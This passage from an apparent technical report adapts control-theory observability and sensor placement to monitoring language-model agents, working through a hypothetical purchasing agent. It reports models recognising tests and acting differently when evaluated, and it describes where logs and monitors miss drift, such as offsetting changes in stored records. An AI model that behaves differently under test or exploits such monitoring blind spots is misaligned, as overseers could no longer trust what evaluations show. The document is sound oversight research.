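A test may also fail because the agent recognises it and behaves differently. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use far better than chance. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple linear probes could separate test prompts from real-use prompts using the activations of all six models studied. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. A model that never mentions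 being tested may still be aware of it, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes.

A test is harder to detect when it runs on a full copy of a working agent, because the copy's files, history and unfinished tasks are real. But an odd request can still reveal the test. The *ContextEcho* probes, for example, began by asking the model to set its coding task aside for "one brief, unrelated question", which hardly resembled its earlier work.

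Realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared simulated use with traditional tests of GPT-5.2. On three measures of whether the model noticed or thought about being tested, the rates in simulated use were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, much closer than the rates in traditional tests. Operators can apply the same idea by taking a task from the agent's own history and changing only the detail that matters, such as the recipient of an email or the amount of a refund. If they instead leave the task unaltered and change the agent's memory, the request contains no sign of a test. The agent could then recognise the test only from the altered memory or from a flaw in the copied environment, such as a wrong date or an email service that never receives a reply.

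## Choosing which internal variables to measure directly

An operator with access to an agent's state still has to decide which parts to read. Many of the 1,627 memory files in Alzahrani's research agent, for example, could probably change without causing harm. Full observability would require the monitor to infer all of them, but an operator mainly needs to know the variables whose drift would do harm. Control theory defines this narrower goal exactly and provides methods for choosing a small set of sensors to meet it.

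### Observing only what matters

In the linear model, suppose the operator cares about a few quantities $z$ that depend on the state $x$:

$$z(t) = Fx(t).$$

Each row of $F$ describes one target. (This $F$ is unrelated to the matrix that described where an unknown input enters the state.) A system is functionally observable with respect to $z$ if its inputs and outputs determine $z$, whether or not they determine the rest of $x$. Montanari, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks*, give the condition as

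$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{bmatrix} \mathcal{O} \\ F \end{bmatrix} = \operatorname{rank}(\mathcal{O}),$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ is the observability matrix. If adding the rows of $F$ doesn't raise the rank, each target is a combination of equations the monitor already has. *Unified Eigenvalue-Eigenspace Criteria for Functional Properties of Linear Systems* (2026) defines the same property in terms of hidden changes: no change that leaves every output alone may alter $z$.

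In the earlier example of a plan and two permanent records, the observability matrix had rank 2. The records' joint contribution to the plan corresponds to the row $(0, 0.2, 0.3)$, which equals the second row of the matrix minus half the first. Adding this row to the matrix leaves the rank at 2, so the monitor can calculate the joint contribution. The first record alone corresponds to $(0, 1, 0)$, which raises the rank to 3 when added, so the monitor can't calculate that record's value.

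Limiting the variables to be inferred can greatly reduce the number of measurements needed and help a monitor tolerate falsified ones. Montanari and colleagues analysed metabolic networks, which describe how substances in a cell turn into one another. Inferring the level of every substance required measuring 8–16% of them, but when only 1% of the substances had to be inferred, measuring 0.17–0.24% was enough. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which studied learned controllers in a mobile phone network, reports that a monitor that needed only the safety-relevant quantity could tolerate three times as many falsified measurements as one that needed the whole state.

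### From a graph to a set of sensors

The rank condition requires exact numbers for the whole system. Montanari and colleagues replaced it with a condition on a graph, which requires only a list of what affects what. Each state variable is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first directly affects the second. A sensor sits on a node and measures it. Their condition has two parts:

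- Every target has a path of arrows to some sensor.
- No target belongs to a minimal dilation. A dilation is a group of nodes whose arrows lead to fewer nodes than the group contains, such as two variables that affect only the same third one. It is minimal if it contains no smaller dilation.

A target with an arrow to itself, meaning that its present value affects its next one, always satisfies the second part. If all targets have such arrows, only the paths matter, and choosing sensors becomes a set-cover problem. Each possible sensor covers the targets that have a path to it, and the aim is to cover all targets with as few sensors as possible. No known method solves all large problems of this kind quickly, so Montanari and colleagues use a greedy algorithm. After finding which targets each sensor would cover, it repeatedly adds the sensor that covers the most uncovered targets, until every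 target is covered.

One study tested functional observers, which estimate only the target variables, on a simulated power grid with 118 connection points and 54 generators. The model has 226 state variables and sensors at 18 points, which were chosen at random, so 18 is not a minimum. An attacker replaces one sensor's readings with a copy of a neighbouring point's. To detect this, each of 100 functional observers uses half of the sensors to estimate what the suspect sensor should be reporting. Within about 0.25 seconds, the gap between the reported and estimated values reliably distinguished an attacked grid from a normal one. Designing these observers took up to a hundred times less computing time than designing observers that estimate the full state.

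A second simulation modeled an epidemic spreading through air travel. The greedy algorithm chose four cities whose death counts were enough to estimate infections in 15 others. Because the epidemic model is nonlinear, the theory no longer guaranteed that the set of sensors was the smallest possible, but the estimates of when infections would peak were still much better than forecasts made without the data.

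### The method applied to a purchasing agent

In principle, the same steps work for a language-model agent. Suppose an agent buys supplies for a company, and a monitor logs its replies and tool calls. The table lists five parts of the agent's state, with examples and harm ratings that are assumptions.

| Variable | Example | Affects the plan in ordinary work? | Trigger condition that adds an arrow | Harm from drift |
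|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current plan | Order 40 chairs from supplier A | It is the plan, and tool calls display it | None needed | Low, because it is visible and ends with the task |
| Standing rules | No order above $5,000 without approval | No | An order above $5,000 | High |
| Supplier records | Supplier A scores 9 out of 10 for reliability | Yes | None needed | High |
| User profile | Cares more about price than speed | Yes | None needed | Moderate |
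| Refusal behaviour | Declines to falsify an invoice | No | A request to falsify one | High |

In ordinary work, the graph has arrows from the supplier records and the user profile to the plan, and from the plan to the output. Each variable also has an arrow to itself because it tends to keep its value. The rules and the refusal behaviour have no path to the output, so the agent would act the same way without them as long as every order is small and every request is honest. A larger order adds an arrow from the rules to the plan, and a dishonest request adds one from the refusal behaviour.

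The plan needs no more sensors, so four targets remain. The next table lists candidate sensors and their assumed costs in arbitrary units. Both kinds of test create their own trigger conditions, so they can cover variables that ordinary work doesn't reveal.

| Candidate sensor | Targets it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log of replies and tool calls | Supplier records, user profile | 2 |
| Search for each rule in the context after every compaction | Standing rules | 2 |
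| Ratings recalculated from delivery receipts | Supplier records | 3 |
| Harmful requests to a copy of the agent | Refusal behaviour | 4 |
| Harmful and forbidden requests to a copy | Standing rules, refusal behaviour | 7 |
| Comparison of all stored memory with a ledger | Supplier records, user profile | 10 |

Since the costs differ, the operator should make the greedy choice by picking the sensor that covers the most new targets per unit of cost. In the first round, the operator adds the log, which covers two targets for 2 units, a ratio of 1. No other sensor exceeds 0.5. In the second round, only the rules and the refusal behaviour remain. The operator adds the rule search, which has a ratio of 0.5, against 0.29 for the wider set of requests and 0.25 for the harmful requests. In the third round, the operator adds the harmful requests, which cover the last target at 0.25, against 0.14 for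 the wider set. The total cost is 8 units.

That is the lowest-cost combination here, but the greedy method doesn't always find it. If the wider set of requests cost 5 instead of 7, its ratio in the second round would be 0.4. The operator would still pick the rule search and then the harmful requests, for a total of 8, although the log and the wider set would cover everything for 7. With so few candidates, the operator can easily check every combination.

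An operator may also want protection against a broken sensor. *Minimum Sensor Placement for Single Robust Observability of Structured Complex Networks* (2015) is about finding sets of sensors that still work after any one of them fails. If a language model judges the answers to the test requests, an unannounced update to that model could be such a failure. The operator could cover the rules and the refusal behaviour twice by adding the wider set of requests with a separate judge, which would bring the total to 15.

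### Where the graph misleads

*Functional Observability, Structural Functional Observability and Optimal Sensor Placement* (Zhang, Fernando and Darouach, 2023) proves that a system can satisfy both parts of the original graph condition and still leave a target unobservable. In its counterexample, two chains of variables lead to one sensor, and no variable affects itself. A value in one chain reaches the sensor after the same number of steps as a value in the other, so the sensor receives only their sum. Neither value belongs to a minimal dilation, so the original condition wrongly classifies both as observable. If every variable affects itself, a path from the target to a sensor is enough to make the target observable. *Generic Diagonalizability, Structural Functional Observability and Output Controllability* (2024) identifies a wider class of systems for which the original condition is correct.

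Every variable in the purchasing agent has an arrow to itself, so this counterexample doesn't apply to it. But "a path is enough" holds only for generic values on the arrows, meaning almost all values, and stored records are one of the exceptions. The supplier records and the user profile both keep their values, so they have the same shared-eigenvalue problem as the two-record example. The agent may order from an expensive, fast supplier because the supplier's rating is high or because the user values speed. If the rating drifts up while the recorded preference for speed drifts down, the orders can stay the same. The log therefore covers neither variable, although the graph indicates that it covers both.

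A stricter test, strong structural observability, would have caught this. A system passes only if it is observable for every choice of nonzero values, and the purchasing agent fails because its two stored records could have equal weights. *Scalable Sensor Placement for Cyclic Networks with Observability Guarantees* (2025) uses this test to place sensors in water networks whose exact parameters are uncertain.

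Correcting the mistake changes which sensors the operator should choose. If the log covers nothing by itself, the set cover solution is to compare all stored memory with the ledger, which raises the total to 16. But the operator can cover both variables for a total of 11 by using the log and recalculating the supplier ratings from receipts, because the plan then depends on only one remaining unknown, the user profile. Adding a direct reading of the first record to the two-record example raises the rank from 2 to 3 in the same way. Set cover does not find this combination because it counts what each sensor covers separately, whereas the rank test evaluates sensors together. Inferring the profile this way requires knowing how strongly each record affects the plan. Nobody has those numbers for a real agent, so the estimate would be rough.

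Agents are also nonlinear, and their graph changes with the input, which is why the purchasing agent needed separate arrows for trigger conditions. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird point out that in a nonlinear system, the observable part of the state can vary as the state changes. The system may still be observable overall if every part of the state becomes observable at some point before the earlier information goes out of date. For an agent, this means a month of varied work could reveal far more than any single day, but only about records the work used.

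An arrow missing from the operator's graph can do as much harm. Suppose the user profile affects the plan, but the operator believes that only the supplier records do. With one record and one plan, the system would be observable if the operator were right, so the operator would wrongly take a steady pattern of orders as proof that the ratings are intact. Dabas and colleagues documented a hidden link of this kind, in which a remark about skimming novels changed the settings of a professional tool. Zhang and colleagues give a case in which an extra link breaks functional observability for almost all parameter values. A sensor that reads only the target reveals its value, but the reading no longer determines the target if a second, unrelated variable also affects the sensor.

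An operator can look for arrows missing from the graph by replaying a task with one variable altered, since a change in the output shows that a path exists. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a tool that records every program an agent starts, every file it accesses and every host it contacts, including those it reaches through a script. If the record includes a file that isn't on the operator's graph, the graph may be incomplete. But the record doesn't show whether the file's contents influenced the decision, and it can't reveal that the agent reused something already in its context.

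A missing path is more informative than a present one. Zhang and colleagues proved that a target without a path to a sensor is not functionally observable, whatever the values of the system's parameters. If the graph includes every real connection, the operator can be sure that ordinary outputs will never reveal the purchasing agent's rules. If the graph is wrong and a path does exist, the operator has wasted one sensor. Trusting a path that reveals nothing is usually a worse mistake.

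### When reading a variable is worth the cost

The following decision rule accounts for how much each harm matters and how long the monitor would have to wait to detect drift, which simply covering every target does not. It combines the results on observability, detection delays and direct measurement, but nobody has tested it on a working agent.

Suppose a variable drifts $\lambda$ times a year, and each task performed after the drift causes an average loss of $\ell$. Let $D_{\text{out}}$ be the number of tasks before the outputs reveal the drift, $D_{\text{read}}$ the number before a direct reading does, and $c$ the yearly cost of taking readings. Reading the variable is worthwhile if

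$$\lambda\,\ell\,(D_{\text{out}} - D_{\text{read}}) > c.$$

For the spending rule, take the rare trigger from the earlier calculation, where an agent that has lost a rule first breaks it after about 2,600 tasks. If each forbidden order loses $5,000, the average loss is about $1.90 per task. If the agent does 20 tasks a day and the operator searches for the rule once a week, a missing rule goes unnoticed for about 70 tasks on average. If this happens twice a year, the weekly search saves

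$$2 \times 1.90 \times (2{,}600 - 70) \approx \$9{,}600.$$

Suppliers' ratings might instead drift in a way that raises the share of bad orders from 1% to 3%, where each bad order costs $100. This drift adds an average loss of $2 per task, almost the same as in the previous example. But the outputs reveal it after about 700 tasks, so a weekly check of the ratings saves only about $2,500 a year. The savings differ between the two examples almost entirely because of how long the outputs take to reveal each drift.

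Real delays can be longer because a fault may not have a visible effect until many steps later. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes how a stale memory record at step 3 of a task can cause a failure that appears at step 18. By then the log contains many other possible causes.

The formula also relies on averages, which are a poor guide to rare disasters. A company that would not survive a leak of its customer data can't treat that leak as a small loss spread over many tasks. With this exception, the rule consists of four questions, which the operator asks about each variable in order:

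1. How much harm could its drift do? If very little, leave it unmeasured. If one failure would be unacceptable, read it without going through the other questions.
2. Do outputs reveal it in ordinary work? If not, and the harm is substantial, read it. If nobody can read it, create the trigger condition in a copy of the agent.
3. How long would detection take? If the outputs do reveal it, estimate the delay and the loss during that time.
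4. What does reading it cost? Read it if the formula favours doing so, and otherwise rely on the outputs.

If drift in a variable could do a lot of harm, and neither reading nor testing the variable works, the remaining option is to limit that harm. For example, if the payment system blocks orders above $5,000, it matters much less whether the purchasing agent remembers the limit.

The next table applies the questions to the main parts of an agent's state.

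| Part of the state | Possible harm | Do ordinary outputs reveal drift? | Delay if the operator only waits | Cost of reading | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | High for rules, low for most task details | Usually for task details, rarely for rules | Until someone makes a forbidden request | Low for whoever runs the harness | Search for every rule after each compaction, and leave task details to the outputs |
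| Stored memory | Varies from entry to entry | Only for entries the agent uses, and often only in combination | Weeks for entries in regular use, possibly years for others | Moderate, with a cost to privacy | Check high-harm entries against an independent source, and sample the rest |
| Weights | Potentially high | In part | Short for a broad change, unlimited for a rare trigger | Low for a checksum, high for an interpretation, impossible for most customers | Check the version, then test copies after every update |
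| Goals | Potentially the highest | Not while the old and new goals call for the same actions | Until the goals conflict | No carrier holds the goal, so there is nothing to read | Create conflicts in copies, and limit permissions |

An operator can make a variable easier to read by changing where the agent keeps it. Zhou and colleagues describe how agent developers are generally moving information and procedures out of the model's weights and into external structures that people can inspect. A spending limit in a file is much easier to check than one that the model learned in training. But an operator can't tell from the file whether the agent obeys the limit.

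### Privacy, storage and signals nobody can interpret

The decision rule counts only the monetary cost of reading a variable, but for stored memory, the harm to users' privacy may matter more. Jarin and colleagues warn that memory can turn a seemingly temporary disclosure into a long-term privacy risk. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) lists intrusive surveillance, unwanted psychological profiling and targeted manipulation as possible misuses of user profiles. A monitor that copies every memory entry into its own log creates a second place from which the information can leak.

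Collecting less doesn't fully solve this, because anyone who obtains the measurements can use them to infer a functionally observable quantity. Zhang and colleagues mention research that found a system keeps a quantity's starting value private exactly when that quantity is not functionally observable. In the purchasing example, measuring the supplier ratings let the monitor infer the user profile without reading it, so it could detect a corrupted profile but would also learn the contents of a correct one. Letting users check their own entries can reduce this conflict. *Personalize-then-Store* recommends that users be able to inspect, edit, correct and delete what an agent remembers about them. They can recognise a false statement about themselves without an auditor seeing it, though they may rarely look.

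Storage is a weaker objection for a single agent. *The Hidden Footprint* (2026) ran one fixed task, in which an agent read 182.7 KB of material and gave one answer, on several agent frameworks. Among those that saved the run, one stored 188 KB and another 1,254 KB. At 20 such tasks a day, an agent would add between 1.4 and 9.2 GB a year, which is cheap to store. A company with 10,000 agents would add up to 92 TB a year, and the choice of framework alone could change that total nearly sevenfold.

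More data also doesn't help if nobody can tell a bad value from a good one. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) argues that conventional methods for finding anomalies in logs can't detect failures specific to agents, such as a flawed plan for dividing up the work. An agent can also finish a task without any visible error and still fail because it stopped too early or analysed the problem superficially. Activations are even harder to interpret, since a probe that worked last month may be unreliable after an update. Operators should therefore list a variable as covered by a sensor only if someone could recognise the variable's harmful values from the sensor's readings. For example, they shouldn't list refusal behaviour as covered by a checksum of the weights.

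The most fundamental objection is that direct measurement may be unnecessary even for important variables. In *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, Gopinath (2026) recalls test pilots who disliked an autopilot that had disconnected the joystick from the aircraft's control surfaces, because they could no longer feel how the aircraft was behaving. He proposed moving the joystick according to an estimate of the aircraft's state, which a parallel model would calculate from available measurements. He concludes that people don't have to measure every internal variable directly if a model can estimate them reliably from the available measurements. For AI systems, he asks whether the estimate is good enough, with adequate bounds on its uncertainty, to support the interventions people need to make.

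This argument works well for some parts of an agent, such as a memory that a program can rebuild from a complete log or supplier ratings that follow from delivery receipts. But Gopinath's condition requires a model of the system, such as the known equations of motion for an aircraft. Nobody has comparable equations for how a language model's weights turn a long context into a decision, so estimates of its refusal behaviour or goals have much weaker support.

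Drift causes a further problem, because it is an influence that the model of the system leaves out. Darouach gives a stricter rank condition for this situation, which treats each value of the unknown input as another unknown. In the earlier example of a wrong note that grew stronger with each correction, the first two outputs are $x_1$ and $0.5x_1 + x_2 + d$, where $x_1$ is the plan, $x_2$ the note and $d$ the correction. They give the matrix

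$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

with one column for each unknown. Adding the row $(0, 1, 0)$ for the note raises the rank from 2 to 3, so the outputs don't determine the note. An operator who assumes that there are no corrections would leave out the third column and wrongly conclude that the note is observable.

An operator who relies on an estimate should therefore still measure the variable directly from time to time. In the power-grid simulation, the observers detected false readings because the researchers compared each estimate with a reported measurement. An operator could likewise rebuild an agent's memory from its log once a week and compare the result with the actual store. A mismatch would show that something had written to memory without being logged.
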